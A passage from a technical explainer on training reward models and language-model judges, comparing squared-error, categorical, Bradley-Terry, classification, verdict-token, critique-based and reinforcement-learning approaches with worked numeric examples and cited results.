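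In principle, the separate outputs don't improve the combined score. A model with one output, trained on ratings combined with the same weights, would have the same target score, because the average of a weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the averages. In practice, separate outputs let developers change the weights without retraining and see, for example, whether a response lost points for length or for errors.

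### Small errors in the wrong order

A low squared error doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. Take two responses whose true scores are 3.0 and 3.2, and two reward models:

| | Scores | Squared error | Order | Bradley-Terry loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 3.0 and 3.2 | | | |
| Model 1 | 3.15 and 3.05 | 0.0225 | Wrong | 0.744 |
| Model 2 | 1.0 and 2.0 | 2.72 | Right | 0.313 |

Model 1's squared error is more than a hundred times smaller than Model 2's, but Model 1 gives the worse response the higher score. The Bradley-Terry loss, computed as if the labeler had chosen the better response, is lower for Model 2.

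The order is certain to be right only when both errors are smaller than half the gap between the true scores. For A and C, rated 4 and 1, errors of up to 1.5 points do no harm. For the two responses in the table, errors above 0.1 can reverse the order. In best-of-N sampling with a large N, the leading candidates are usually close in quality, so this is where a regression model's small errors matter most. (Whether comparisons do better here when both losses have the same data to learn from is a question for experiments.)

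*REAL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models as judges, proves that the average rating, given the information available to the model, minimises squared error and also gives the highest possible Pearson correlation between predicted and true scores. This correlation is 1 when the predicted and true scores lie on a rising straight line. Multiplying the average by a positive number or adding a constant leaves the correlation unchanged, so a high correlation doesn't show that a predicted score of 3 corresponds to a rating of 3.

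### Keeping the distribution of ratings

Another approach is to treat each rating as a category. For a scale from 0 to 4, the model has five outputs, which a softmax turns into probabilities. The loss is the cross-entropy between these probabilities and the labeler's rating. If a response is rated 4, 4 and 0, the loss is lowest when the model gives a probability of two-thirds to 4 and one-third to 0.

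The average is still available, as the sum of each rating times its probability:

$$0 \times \tfrac{1}{3} + 4 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 2.67$$

The model also preserves disagreement among the ratings. Ratings of 3, 3 and 2 also average to 2.67, so a squared-error model would learn the same score for both responses. The categories show that the first response has a one-in-three chance of a zero and the second has none. A cautious developer can then rank responses by the chance of a rating of at least 2, which is 67% for the first response and 100% for the second.

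Plain cross-entropy's weakness is that it ignores the distance between ratings. Suppose the labeler's rating is 4. One model gives 4 and 3 a probability of 0.5 each, and another gives 4 and 0 a probability of 0.5 each. The loss is 0.693 for both, although the average predicted score is 3.5 for the first and 2 for the second. This matters when there is little data, because the model has to learn separately that a response rated 4 resembles one rated 3. With enough data, it would learn the right frequencies for every category anyway.

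There are two ways to put the distance back. Ordinal regression keeps a single score $r$ and learns a set of thresholds $t_0 < t_1 < t_2 < t_3$ shared by all responses:

$$P(\text{rating} > k) = \sigma(r - t_k)$$

With thresholds at −2, −1, 0.5 and 2, a response with a score of 1 has probabilities of 0.05, 0.07, 0.26, 0.35 and 0.27 for the ratings from 0 to 4. This resembles the Bradley-Terry model, except that the labeler compares the response with fixed thresholds instead of with another response. The thresholds needn't be evenly spaced, so the step from 3 to 4 can be harder than the step from 1 to 2. But the model can't represent a split like 4, 4 and 0. It could make both ends probable and the middle ratings improbable only if the thresholds nearly coincided, which would make the middle ratings improbable for every response.

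The other way is to spread the target over neighboring categories. Farebrother and colleagues compare two versions. "Two-hot" is for targets that fall between categories. It splits the probability between the nearest two so that the average comes out exactly right, and a target of 2.67 becomes 0.33 on 2 and 0.67 on 3. (The formula printed in their paper has the two weights swapped, which would make the average 2.33.) The second version, HL-Gauss, draws a bell curve around the target and gives each category the area of the curve that falls within it. They recommend tuning the ratio of the curve's standard deviation to the width of a category, and used 0.75 by default in their own experiments. With that ratio, a rating of 2 becomes:

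| Category | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target probability | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.02 |

A prediction of 3 now has a lower loss than a prediction of 4. On a scale this short, though, part of the curve around a rating of 4 lies beyond the highest rating. Rescaling the rest of the curve gives an average of 3.63 instead of 4, so the categories should extend beyond the highest and lowest ratings.

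Farebrother and colleagues tested these losses on value functions, networks that predict how much reward an agent will collect from a given point onward. On 60 Atari games, HL-Gauss did better than squared error and two-hot did worse. In a robot-grasping task, peak performance was 67% higher with HL-Gauss than with squared error. The team also trained a softmax output with squared error, which brought no gain, so the improvement comes from the cross-entropy loss.

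A value function's targets shift during training because the network computes them partly from its own predictions, whereas the ratings used to train a reward model stay fixed. Noise is a problem for both. In the experiments on value functions, HL-Gauss degraded more slowly than squared error when random noise was added to the rewards, and the two losses performed about equally well when the randomness was removed from the games. Since ratings are noisy, some of HL-Gauss's advantage may carry over to reward models, but how much is unknown until someone tests it on them.

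### Ratings that a language model writes

A language model that acts as a judge usually writes its rating as a token, such as "4", and its developers usually train it with cross-entropy on that token. This makes it a classifier over ratings, and as with other classifiers trained this way, the loss ignores how far a wrong rating is from the correct one. *TRACT* (Chiang, Lee and Lukasik, 2025) points out that if the correct rating is 1, the loss penalises probability on "5" no more than probability on "2".

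One remedy that needs no training is for the developer to average the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, instead of taking the most probable one. If the judge gives "4" a probability of 0.4 and "3", "2" and "1" 0.2 each, the most probable rating is 4 but the average is 2.8. The average is the best choice for keeping squared error small, while the most probable rating is best for matching the exact label as often as possible.

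Regression-aware fine-tuning (RAFT), which Lukasik, Meng and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Better Autoregressive Regression with LLMs via Regression-Aware Fine-Tuning*, trains on that average directly:

$$L_{\text{RAFT}} = \Big(\sum_k k \, P(k) - s\Big)^2$$

Here $P(k)$ is the probability that the judge assigns to rating $k$. Chiang and colleagues added written reasoning before the rating. They trained the judge with cross-entropy on the reasoning and with both losses on the rating. They also trained it on reasoning it had generated itself. The table gives the average Pearson correlation on four test sets for a 7-billion-parameter model. The training data were about 100,000 responses rated by GPT-4.

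| Reasoning | Loss on the rating | Score taken from | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Cross-entropy | Written rating | 0.488 |
| None | RAFT | Average | 0.623 |
| Own | Cross-entropy | Written rating | 0.521 |
| Own | Cross-entropy | Average | 0.617 |
| Own | Cross-entropy and RAFT | Average | 0.650 |

In the last three rows, reading the average adds 0.096 and changing the loss adds another 0.033. Anyone who already has a judge trained with cross-entropy and can see its probabilities can therefore get most of the improvement. Sampling several ratings from an ordinary judge and averaging them also raised its correlation, as expected, because the sample average approximates the average read from the probabilities.

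Without reasoning, RAFT's gain was 0.042 on the test set most like the training data (from 0.890 to 0.932) and between 0.138 and 0.204 on the other three.

RAFT, however, gives up the advantage of categories. If the rating is 3, the loss is zero both for a judge that gives 3 a probability of 1 and for a judge that splits its probability evenly between 1 and 5. The probabilities are then no longer a reliable measure of disagreement, unless the developer keeps some cross-entropy in the loss, as Chiang and colleagues did. *RELISH* (2026), which compares several ways of getting numbers from language models, doesn't rescale the probabilities of the candidate ratings to add up to 1, and neither does the original method. If a judge gives "4" a probability of 0.9 and the rest goes to tokens that aren't ratings, the score is therefore 3.6 instead of 4.

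Cross-entropy is not always worse at predicting numbers. Song and Bahri (2025), in *Decoding-based Regression*, found that models trained with ordinary cross-entropy to write numbers as text matched standard regression methods on tabular data and could also represent distributions of any shape. Plausibly, cross-entropy does as well as squared error when there are enough data to learn the whole distribution, and squared error helps most when data are scarce or the test data are unlike the training data.

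### Right-or-wrong labels

For a mathematical solution that is either right or wrong, the usual loss is binary cross-entropy. With a label $z$ of 1 for right and 0 for wrong, it is

$$L = -z \ln \sigma(r) - (1-z)\ln\big(1-\sigma(r)\big)$$

Developers call a reward model trained this way a verifier. If it gives a solution a score of 1.2, the predicted probability that the solution is right is 0.769. If the solution is right, the loss is 0.263 and training pushes the score up with a gradient of magnitude 0.231. If it is wrong, the loss is 1.463 and training pushes the score down with a gradient of magnitude 0.769.

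Binary cross-entropy on right/wrong labels is the Bradley-Terry loss with the second response's score set to zero. This fixes the zero point, so on any problem a score above zero means that the response is more likely right than wrong. If 70% of the solutions that the model cannot distinguish are right, the loss is lowest when their score is 0.85, the log odds of 0.7. As with Bradley-Terry, scores keep growing in magnitude if the labels are consistent and the network can fit them all.

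A verifier can achieve a low loss without learning to check solutions. Suppose the policy solves half the problems 90% of the time and the other, harder half 10% of the time. A verifier that recognises only the difficulty of the problem can score every solution to an easy problem 2.2 and every solution to a hard one −2.2. Its loss is 0.325, less than half the 0.693 from guessing, and it classifies 90% of solutions correctly. But it gives all solutions to the same problem the same score, so it is useless for best-of-N sampling. Training on pairs with one right and one wrong solution to the same problem removes this shortcut, because the difficulty cancels out. A developer who trains on single labels should at least measure how well the verifier separates right from wrong solutions to the same problem.

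The label also reflects only what the checking program tests, so a solution that reaches the right answer by a wrong argument gets a 1. With labels for individual steps, developers can apply the same loss at the end of each step, which lowers the score where the argument goes wrong.

### Splitting a preference pair into two labels

Binary cross-entropy can also replace the Bradley-Terry loss on preference pairs. The developer labels each chosen response 1 and each rejected response 0, discards the pairing, and trains an ordinary classifier. The classifier's logit then serves as the reward.

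Sun and colleagues, whose analysis of the Bradley-Terry model came up earlier, justify this with what they call order consistency. A learned reward $\hat r$ is order consistent if, for any two responses with different true rewards,

$$(\hat r_1 - \hat r_2)(r_1 - r_2) > 0$$

That is, the learned scores rank responses as the true ones would. Best-of-N sampling needs nothing more. The Bradley-Terry loss aims higher, at correct probabilities for every comparison, and Sun and colleagues argue that this is a harder problem than developers need to solve. (Reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between scores, so order may not be enough there.)

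Their case for splitting the pair rests on a union bound, the rule that the probability of at least one of two events is no greater than the sum of their probabilities. In terms of errors, it reads:

$$P(\text{at least one label wrong}) \le P(\text{chosen label wrong}) + P(\text{rejected label wrong})$$

If the classifier mislabels 5% of chosen responses and 5% of rejected responses, at most 10% of pairs contain an error. In the remaining pairs, it scores the chosen response above its threshold and the rejected one below it, so the order is right. Minimising the two error rates separately therefore keeps the number of misordered pairs low.

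In both the original paper and its conference version, *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025), the printed inequality uses the probabilities of agreement instead of error. As printed, it means that the probability of getting both labels right is at most the sum of the probabilities of getting each one right. This is true, but the argument needs an upper bound on the probability of error. With 95% accuracy on each label, the printed bound is 1.9, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

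Sun and colleagues also prove that a model that agrees with the labelers often enough will mostly agree with the true order. The proof requires agreement above 85%. On the rough estimate from earlier, even a perfect reward model would agree with only about 84% of human labels, so the guarantee doesn't apply to human labels.

The two losses also have different gradients. For the pair with scores of 1.2 and 0.4, the Bradley-Terry loss raises the chosen score and lowers the rejected one with gradients of equal size, 0.310. Binary cross-entropy raises the chosen score with a gradient of 0.231 and lowers the rejected one with a gradient of 0.599. The gradient on the rejected score is larger because binary cross-entropy treats any rejected response that scores above zero as an error, even when the pair is already in the right order.

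### The experiments

Sun and colleagues compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 training runs. They generated responses with six language models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without fine-tuning on demonstrations), using prompts from one dataset about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. In place of human labelers, they used an existing reward model and treated its scores as the true scores. They simulated labeling mistakes by making a correct label more likely when the gap in true score was larger. Between 5% and 38% of the labels were wrong.

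The team ran every response through Gemma 2B once, kept the resulting list of numbers (its embedding), and trained only small reward models on these embeddings, which ordinary processors could handle. They trained the same three-layer network with each loss, and also tried a classifier made of decision trees, which can't easily be trained on pairs. To evaluate a reward model, they generated 500 responses to each test prompt, used the reward model to pick one, and measured how much the true score improved.

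Classification generally did better than Bradley-Terry, and its performance fell less as labels became noisier. It did better at every amount of data from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons. Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. By the 84% estimate, human labels are wrong more often than that, in the range where classification did better.

This result is a little surprising, because the simulated labelers followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly: the probability that a label was correct was the sigmoid of a constant times the difference in true score. Wrong assumptions therefore can't explain why Bradley-Terry did worse. More likely, the pairwise network fitted the noise more closely. The experiments used one default configuration throughout, so tuning might have narrowed the gap. The result also may not hold when developers train the whole language model, as they usually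 do, since a network that can change its hidden states can fit noise in many more ways. And best-of-500 sampling depends only on which response scores highest, so the experiments don't show whether the differences between a classifier's scores are accurate.

In the same runs, comparing responses across prompts improved the reward models under both losses, especially when the two responses to a prompt were of similar quality. One setup took ten responses to each prompt and paired the two middle ones. Reward models trained on those pairs often gave no improvement, and pairing responses from different prompts helped substantially. Randomly sampled pairs were nearly as similar in quality as the middle ones, so the problem is probably common. But the stand-in labeler scores each response separately, so comparisons across prompts are no harder for it than comparisons within a prompt. People may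 make more mistakes on them, which would reduce the gain.

### When the opponents are not random

Once the pairs are split, the label of a response depends partly on its opponent, which the classifier isn't given. The classifier therefore learns the probability that a response wins against whatever opponents the data contain. If every response's opponents are drawn at random from the same pool, this probability rises with quality, so the classifier ranks the responses correctly.

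The gaps do change. Suppose half the opponents have a quality of 0, the other half have a quality of 4, and labelers follow the Bradley-Terry model. A response of quality 2 wins half the time, so its logit is 0. A response of quality 3 wins 61% of the time, so its logit is 0.45. The true gap of 1 shrinks to 0.45, but the better response still scores higher.

Now suppose that the pairing isn't random. A response of quality 2 meets one of quality 0 and wins, so it gets the label 1. A response of quality 3 meets one of quality 4 and loses, so it gets the label 0. A classifier trained on these labels learns to score the response of quality 2 above the one of quality 3. If many labelers judge the same two pairs, the scores settle at the log odds of winning:

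| True quality | Opponent's quality | Chance of winning | Classifier's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 12% | −2 |
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 27% | −1 |
| 4 | 3 | 73% | 1 |

The response of quality 2 now outranks even the one of quality 4, and a best-of-4 selection would return it. The union bound still holds because the classifier puts both training pairs in the right order, but it doesn't cover pairs that were never compared. The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't push the network towards this wrong ranking, since the true qualities of 0, 2, 3 and 4 are among the scores that minimise it. However, it doesn't determine how the responses of quality 2 and 3 should rank either, because nobody compared them.

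The main experiments of Sun and colleagues used pairs of random samples from one model, which is the favourable case. Real datasets are often built differently. For example, the UltraFeedback pairs described earlier always include the highest-rated response to a prompt, so a response rated 3 gets the label 1 if its rivals were poor, while a response rated 4 gets the label 0 if it lost to a 5. The labels still agree with the ratings within each prompt, but the network learns from all the prompts together, and across them some mediocre responses are marked as winners and some good ones as losers. With such data, it is safer to keep the pairs together, or to train on the ratings themselves if they are available.

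## Training the model to write a verdict

A language model can also classify a response without a new output layer, by answering a question about it. The developer puts the problem and a solution in a prompt, adds "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and fine-tunes the model to reply "Yes" to right solutions and "No" to wrong ones. The loss is the cross-entropy on that one word, the verdict token:

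$$L = \begin{cases} -\ln P(\text{Yes}) & \text{if the solution is right} \\ -\ln P(\text{No}) & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

The score of a new solution is the probability the model assigns to "Yes". *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) calls a model trained this way a direct verifier because it gives its verdict without reasoning first.

The loss is nearly the same as the binary cross-entropy used to train an ordinary verifier. Write $z_{\text{Yes}}$ and $z_{\text{No}}$ for the logits of the two words. If all other tokens have negligible probability, the softmax shrinks to a sigmoid:

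$$P(\text{Yes}) = \sigma(z_{\text{Yes}} - z_{\text{No}})$$

Logits of 2 and 0.8 differ by 1.2, so the probability and the loss are the same as for a verifier whose added output layer gives a score of 1.2.

If the other tokens do have some probability, the loss gains one term:

$$-\ln P(\text{Yes}) = -\ln \sigma(z_{\text{Yes}} - z_{\text{No}}) - \ln\big(P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})\big)$$

When 10% of the probability is on other tokens, the extra term is 0.105. This term trains the model to answer with one of the two words, which is easy to learn, so it soon falls close to zero. A developer who reads scores from a model without this training should divide $P(\text{Yes})$ by $P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})$. Otherwise, probability on other tokens would lower the score, as it does with written ratings.

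Even the output layer has the same form. Each logit is a weighted sum of the last hidden state, so (leaving out any bias) the difference is

$$z_{\text{Yes}} - z_{\text{No}} = (w_{\text{Yes}} - w_{\text{No}}) \cdot h_{\text{last}}$$

and a scalar layer with the weights $w_{\text{Yes}} - w_{\text{No}}$ would give the same score. The difference lies in where training starts. A new layer usually starts with random weights, while the weights for "Yes" and "No" come from pretraining, and the question in the prompt steers the hidden state towards an answer.

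This head start seems to matter little on familiar data. Zhang and colleagues found that the direct verifier performed about as well as a classifier or slightly better. Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, had an 8-billion-parameter model name the better of two responses in a single token. Before fine-tuning, it was right on 52% of UltraFeedback pairs, barely above chance. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy to 73 to 74%, about the same as a Bradley-Terry model's.

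The gap was large on unfamiliar data. After training on pairs of solutions in mathematics, code and logic, the Bradley-Terry model did worse than chance on RewardBench's reasoning pairs, while the model with a verdict token scored 70.8%. That model was also given both responses at once, so the pretrained output layer may not explain the whole gap.

### Two responses in one prompt

For preference pairs, the prompt can contain both responses, with "A" or "B" as the verdict. The loss is again the cross-entropy on one token. The model never computes a separate score for each response, so it can represent cyclic preferences, which a Bradley-Terry model can't.

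A drawback of training the model to write a verdict is that the verdict can depend on which response comes first. Swapping the responses in a Bradley-Terry model always flips the sign of the score difference, but it doesn't necessarily flip the sign of the difference between the logits of "A" and "B". *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect on pairs with checkable answers. An 8-billion-parameter model not trained as a judge chose correctly 54.7% of the time in one order and 54.1% in the other, but it was right in both orders on only 30.2% of pairs. That is close to the 29.6% expected if its correctness in one order were independent of its correctness in the other.

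Training on both orders of each pair helps reduce the judge's bias toward a response's position, and so does judging each pair in both orders and discarding the pairs on which the verdicts disagree. A judge that scores one response at a time avoids this bias but can give both responses the same score.

### Adding a critique

A verdict on a long solution is a lot to ask of a single token. The model has no room to redo the arithmetic before it answers. Developers therefore let it write a critique first and train it with the sequence loss on the critique and the verdict together:

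$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln P(c_t \mid x, y, c_{<t}) \; - \; \ln P(v \mid x, y, c)$$

Here $c_t$ is the critique's token at position $t$, $c_{<t}$ is the critique up to that point, and $v$ is the verdict.

Suppose the critique has 199 tokens with an average loss of 0.5 nats each (a nat is the unit of a loss computed with natural logarithms), and the verdict has a loss of 0.69, as it would if the model guessed between two options at random. The total is 99.5 + 0.69 = 100.19, and the verdict accounts for 0.7% of it. Perfect judgement would lower the total by 0.69, but so would reducing the average loss on the critique's tokens from 0.5 to 0.4965. The loss curve therefore shows almost nothing about how well the model judges, and developers have to measure the accuracy of the verdicts separately, as Zhang and colleagues did to choose their checkpoints.

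The 0.7% figure somewhat overstates the problem. Much of the critique's loss is unavoidable because a critic can phrase the same point in many ways. Once the model has learned how often each phrasing occurs, the gradients from that unavoidable loss cancel on average, but the verdict's gradient doesn't cancel as long as the model could still judge better.

A bigger difficulty is that the critique reveals the verdict. Take response C from the ice example, "Because ice is colder than water", with the critique "Temperature does not decide what floats; density does." During training, the model predicts the verdict with this critique from the data already in its context, which makes "No" almost certain. The loss on the verdict drops close to zero as soon as the model can infer the verdict from a critique, which is much easier than judging a response. The model has to judge the response earlier,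 when it predicts the word "not", but the sequence loss gives that word no more weight than the choice between "decide" and "determine". A model can learn to write convincing critiques with matching verdicts well before it learns to detect errors.

For the same reason, giving the verdict more weight in the loss has limited benefit. With a weight of 100, the verdict starts at 41% of the total loss, but its share falls to 1% once the model has learned to infer the verdict from the critique and the verdict's own loss is down to 0.01. The extra weight trains the model to give verdicts that agree with its critiques. This helps if its verdicts would otherwise contradict them, but it doesn't improve the critiques.

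### Which critiques to train on

People can write critiques for training, but most developers generate them with a model. The cheapest method is to have the model judge each training example several times, keep the critiques that end in the correct verdict, and fine-tune the model on those. This is a form of STaR, the "self-taught reasoner" method.

Keeping only the critiques with a correct verdict lets many bad ones through, because a guess is right half the time. Suppose the model finds the deciding point in 30% of its critiques and guesses in the rest. Then 30% of critiques reach the correct verdict for a good reason and 35% reach it by luck, so more than half of those that pass the filter are lucky guesses.

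The table shows Mahan and colleagues' results for different critiques, using the same 8-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback pairs. Each result is a majority vote over 32 critiques.

| Critiques used in training | UltraFeedback | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 67.8% | 75.2% or 77.8% |
| The model's own, filtered by verdict | 67.4% | 77.1% |
| GPT-4's | 62.9% | 69.6% |
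| GPT-4's, then two rounds of the model's own | 71.7% | 78.3% |
| The model's own, right against wrong | 73.9% | 81.9% |

The paper gives two figures for the untrained model on RewardBench. Fine-tuning on filtered critiques did not improve the model, but training with cross-entropy on the verdict token alone, with no critique, had reached 73 to 74% on the same UltraFeedback pairs. The labels therefore clearly contained a signal, which the model failed to learn when the verdict came at the end of a long critique.

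Training on GPT-4's critiques made the judge worse, although GPT-4 was the stronger model. A small model can imitate a strong critic's style without being able to make the same observations, and when it judges, it has to continue from its own text. This would explain why further rounds of training on its own critiques reversed the decline.

Another method shows the model the right verdict and asks for a critique that supports it, so that even hard examples get a critique. In the experiments of Mahan and colleagues, a judge trained on such critiques matched the best result on UltraFeedback but scored below the untrained model on RewardBench. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that critiques written with a hint sometimes take shortcuts, especially on reasoning tasks. A model that has been given the verdict can write a critique supporting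 it without finding the error.

The method in the last row of the table also uses the critiques that filtering discards. Mahan and colleagues paired critiques that led to the right verdict with critiques that led to the wrong one and trained on these pairs with the DPO loss. Text that right and wrong critiques share has little effect on this loss, so training focuses on their differences. This method scored 6.5 points higher than filtering on UltraFeedback.

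### Averaging over several critiques

A model that writes a critique has in effect committed itself by the time it reaches the verdict, so the probability of "Yes" is usually close to 0 or 1. The developer can recover a graded score by sampling $K$ critiques and averaging:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} P(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, c^{(i)})$$

If three critiques give 0.98, 0.95 and 0.03, the score is the average, 0.65. This average estimates the probability that the model would answer "Yes" across all the critiques it might write. Averaging doesn't help a scalar reward model, which gives the same response the same score every time.

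Averaging the verdicts of many critiques reduces random error, but it can't correct a mistake that most of the critiques make. Suppose a solution is wrong, and each critique independently has a 60% chance of catching the error. Each critique gives a probability of 0 or 1 that the solution is correct, and the solution passes if the average is above one half. A single critique passes the wrong solution 40% of the time, but the average of 32 critiques passes it only 9% of the time. If each critique has only a 40% chance of catching the error, averaging raises the pass rate from 60% to 84%.

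In practice, sampling several critiques brings modest gains. Mahan and colleagues gained between 1.6 and 4.9 points from voting over 32 critiques, depending on the training data and the test. Liu and colleagues trained a judge that writes a score from 1 to 10 for each response, and they add up the scores from several critiques. Their average over several benchmarks rose from 67.9% with one sampled critique to 70.6% with 8 and 71.0% with 32.

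They raised the result to 72.8% by selecting among the critiques. They trained a scalar reward model as a classifier, using binary cross-entropy, to predict whether a critique had led to the right scores, and kept the half of the 32 critiques it scored highest.

### Generative verifiers against a classifier

Zhang and colleagues made the most direct comparison between a classifier and the two kinds of generative verifier. For mathematics, they used about 7,200 training problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Gemini 1.0 Pro generated 50 solutions to each problem, and they kept up to 16 right and 16 wrong ones. They fine-tuned Gemma models with 2, 7 and 9 billion parameters as verifiers. They then had each verifier choose from the same solutions and measured how many problems best-of-N sampling solved.

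The critiques also came from Gemini 1.0 Pro. To avoid critiques that reached the right verdict by luck, the team gave the model another solution with the correct answer to compare step by step. The verifier did not receive this reference solution. The team also dropped every solution for which half or more of the critiques gave a different verdict from the answer checker. Critiques written with a reference made clearly better training data than those written without one, and several critiques per solution were better than one.

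One of their examples shows what a critique can add. Two streaming services cost $10 each, with a 20% discount for buying both, but the solution treated $10 as the price of the pair and arrived at $8. The classifier gave this solution a score of 0.999. The verifier that wrote critiques calculated the correct price of $16 and gave the solution an average score of 0.0015.

On GSM8K, choosing from 16 solutions with the critique-writing verifier raised the share of solved problems from 73% to 93.4%. Other tests used harder problems than any in the training set. The table gives results on four mathematics subjects from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with each of the two verifiers choosing from 32 solutions.

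| Subject | One solution, no verifier | Classifier | Critique, then verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| High-school mathematics | 52.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| College mathematics | 47.6% | 53.0% | 56.1% |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 50.0% | 53.5% |

The critique's advantage grows from 0.5 points to 3.5 as the subjects get further from grade-school problems, but the classifier still provides most of the improvement in every subject. The college mathematics and abstract algebra tests have only 100 questions each, so the gains there amount to three or four questions, and the pattern across all four subjects is better evidence than any one row.

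On MATH, a set of competition problems, the critique-writing verifier matched the classifier's best-of-32 result with about 5 solutions, 6.4 times fewer. This didn't save computation, because by default the verifier wrote 32 critiques of each solution. Five solutions therefore need 160 critiques, while the classifier only reads 32 solutions. The critiques came from a smaller model than the solutions did, which narrows the difference in computation. On college mathematics, even one critique per solution was enough to beat the classifier.

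Unlike the classifier, both kinds of generative verifier were also trained by default to write correct solutions, with the sequence loss on those solutions weighted at a quarter for GSM8K. This extra training improved the verdicts of both kinds, although too much of it made them worse. The direct verifier's slight advantage over the classifier may therefore come from the added solutions rather than the verdict token. The added solutions can't explain the larger gain from critiques, since the direct verifier also learned from correct solutions.

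The sequence loss worked here, though it failed for Mahan and colleagues, for two reasons. The critiques were better because the reference solution left less to chance, and the task is better suited to critiques. The model can find a wrong step in a calculation by redoing the step, but a preference between two chat responses often depends on taste, and the model can't work out whose taste the labels reflect by writing at length about the responses.

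### Rewarding the right verdict

Recent judges deal with the small share of the verdict in the loss by training on the verdict's outcome instead. The model writes several critiques of the same example, a program compares each verdict with the label, and training makes the critiques that ended well more probable. Most of the work uses GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares each sample with the others in its group. If sample $i$ earns a reward $R_i$, its advantage is

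$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

and, in simplified form, training minimises

$$L = -\frac{1}{G} \sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \ln P(c_i, v_i \mid x, y)$$

where $G$ is the size of the group. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the starting model, as in RLHF.

Reinforcement learning uses the sequence loss again, but weights each text according to whether its verdict was right. Suppose 6 of 8 sampled critiques reach the right verdict and earn a reward of 1, and the other 2 earn 0. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right critique a weight, called its advantage, of 0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. Fine-tuning on filtered critiques uses weights of 1 and 0 instead. Reinforcement learning also makes the wrong critiques less likely, and it samples new ones as the model changes.

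If all 8 samples are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the example. Developers therefore often select examples of medium difficulty.

Standardisation also means that rewards of 1 and −1 give the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports that a bonus for consistent verdicts had no effect for the same reason. The bonus doubled the reward of every right verdict in a group, and dividing by the standard deviation cancelled the doubling.

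Raychev and colleagues compared training methods for a 4-billion-parameter judge of short stories. The labels came from a larger judge trained on Reddit votes.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60.0% |
| Own critiques, filtered by verdict | 60.7% |
| Reasoning copied from a 32-billion-parameter model | 64.7% |
| Reinforcement learning on the verdict | 83.2% |

The first three rows agree with Mahan and colleagues' findings. The increase in the last row is unusually large, probably because the training and test pairs came from the same source and a model labeled all of them consistently. An untrained model has no information about that labeler's preferences.

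On general benchmarks the gains are much smaller. Liu and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter judge, DeepSeek-GRM, to write its own criteria for each question, then a critique, then the scores. They first fine-tuned it on filtered critiques, then used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 if the judge gave the best response the strictly highest score and −1 otherwise. Reinforcement learning raised the average over their benchmarks from 68.8% to 69.9%. Fine-tuning first helped but wasn't essential, since reinforcement learning alone raised the average from 66.1% to 68.7%.

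Writing a critique does not guarantee that a model will judge better, even on tasks with checkable answers. A Bradley-Terry model built from the same base model as DeepSeek-GRM and compatible training data averaged 68.6%. On tasks with checkable answers it scored 66.7%, well ahead of DeepSeek-GRM's 59.8%.

*J1* isolates the effect of reinforcement learning better, because Whitehouse and colleagues used the same 22,000 synthetic pairs that had been used to train an earlier judge, EvalPlanner, with two rounds of DPO. For chat prompts, a model wrote the rejected response by answering a distorted version of the prompt. For mathematics, the rejected response has a wrong final answer. On PPE, a benchmark that combines human preferences with checkable tasks, accuracy rose from 54.1% to 59.8% for 8-billion-parameter models and from 67.9% to 69.6% for 70-billion-parameter models.

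The team also tried different rewards for the 8-billion-parameter judge. The table shows how often each version was right on PPE's checkable tasks regardless of the order of the responses. The last column gives the share of pairs on which the verdict flipped when the responses were swapped. For judges that score one response at a time, it gives the share on which the two scores tied.

| Judge | Right in both orders | Flips or ties |
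|---|---|---|
| Pairs, untrained | 30.2% | 44.1% |
| Pairs, reward for each right verdict | 39.1% | 36.8% |
| Pairs, with a reward for being right in both orders | 43.9% | 28.7% |
| Single responses, untrained | 42.9% | 25.1% |
| Single responses, reward for the right order of scores | 53.8% | 9.4% |

The judge in the last row writes a score from 0 to 10 for each response separately and receives a reward of 1 if the chosen response scores higher. It did best, although its only labels were comparisons. But its scores mean even less than those of a Bradley-Terry model, because training determines neither the zero point nor the size of the gaps. Scores of 8 and 7 earn the same reward as 9 and 1, or as 3 and 2.

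Other judges are trained the same way. Whitehouse and colleagues name RM-R1 and JudgeLRM as concurrent work on training judges by reinforcement learning. *Rewarding Creativity* describes a 2026 judge of stories trained first with supervised learning and then with GRPO, using a reward of 1 or 0 for each verdict. Its developers kept only pairs on which several teacher models agreed in both presentation orders.

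Rewarding the verdict has a cost that cross-entropy doesn't have. Suppose labelers choose A over C 84% of the time, and the judge answers "A" with probability $q$. The cross-entropy is lowest at $q = 0.84$. The expected reward is

$$0.84\,q + 0.16\,(1 - q)$$

which is 0.73 at $q = 0.84$ but rises to 0.84 at $q = 1$. The judge earns most by always giving the more popular verdict, so its probabilities no longer show how divided the labelers are. Averaging over many critiques doesn't bring this back if they all end in the same verdict. A developer who needs calibrated probabilities should keep some cross-entropy on the verdict or recalibrate the scores on held-out labels.

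### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

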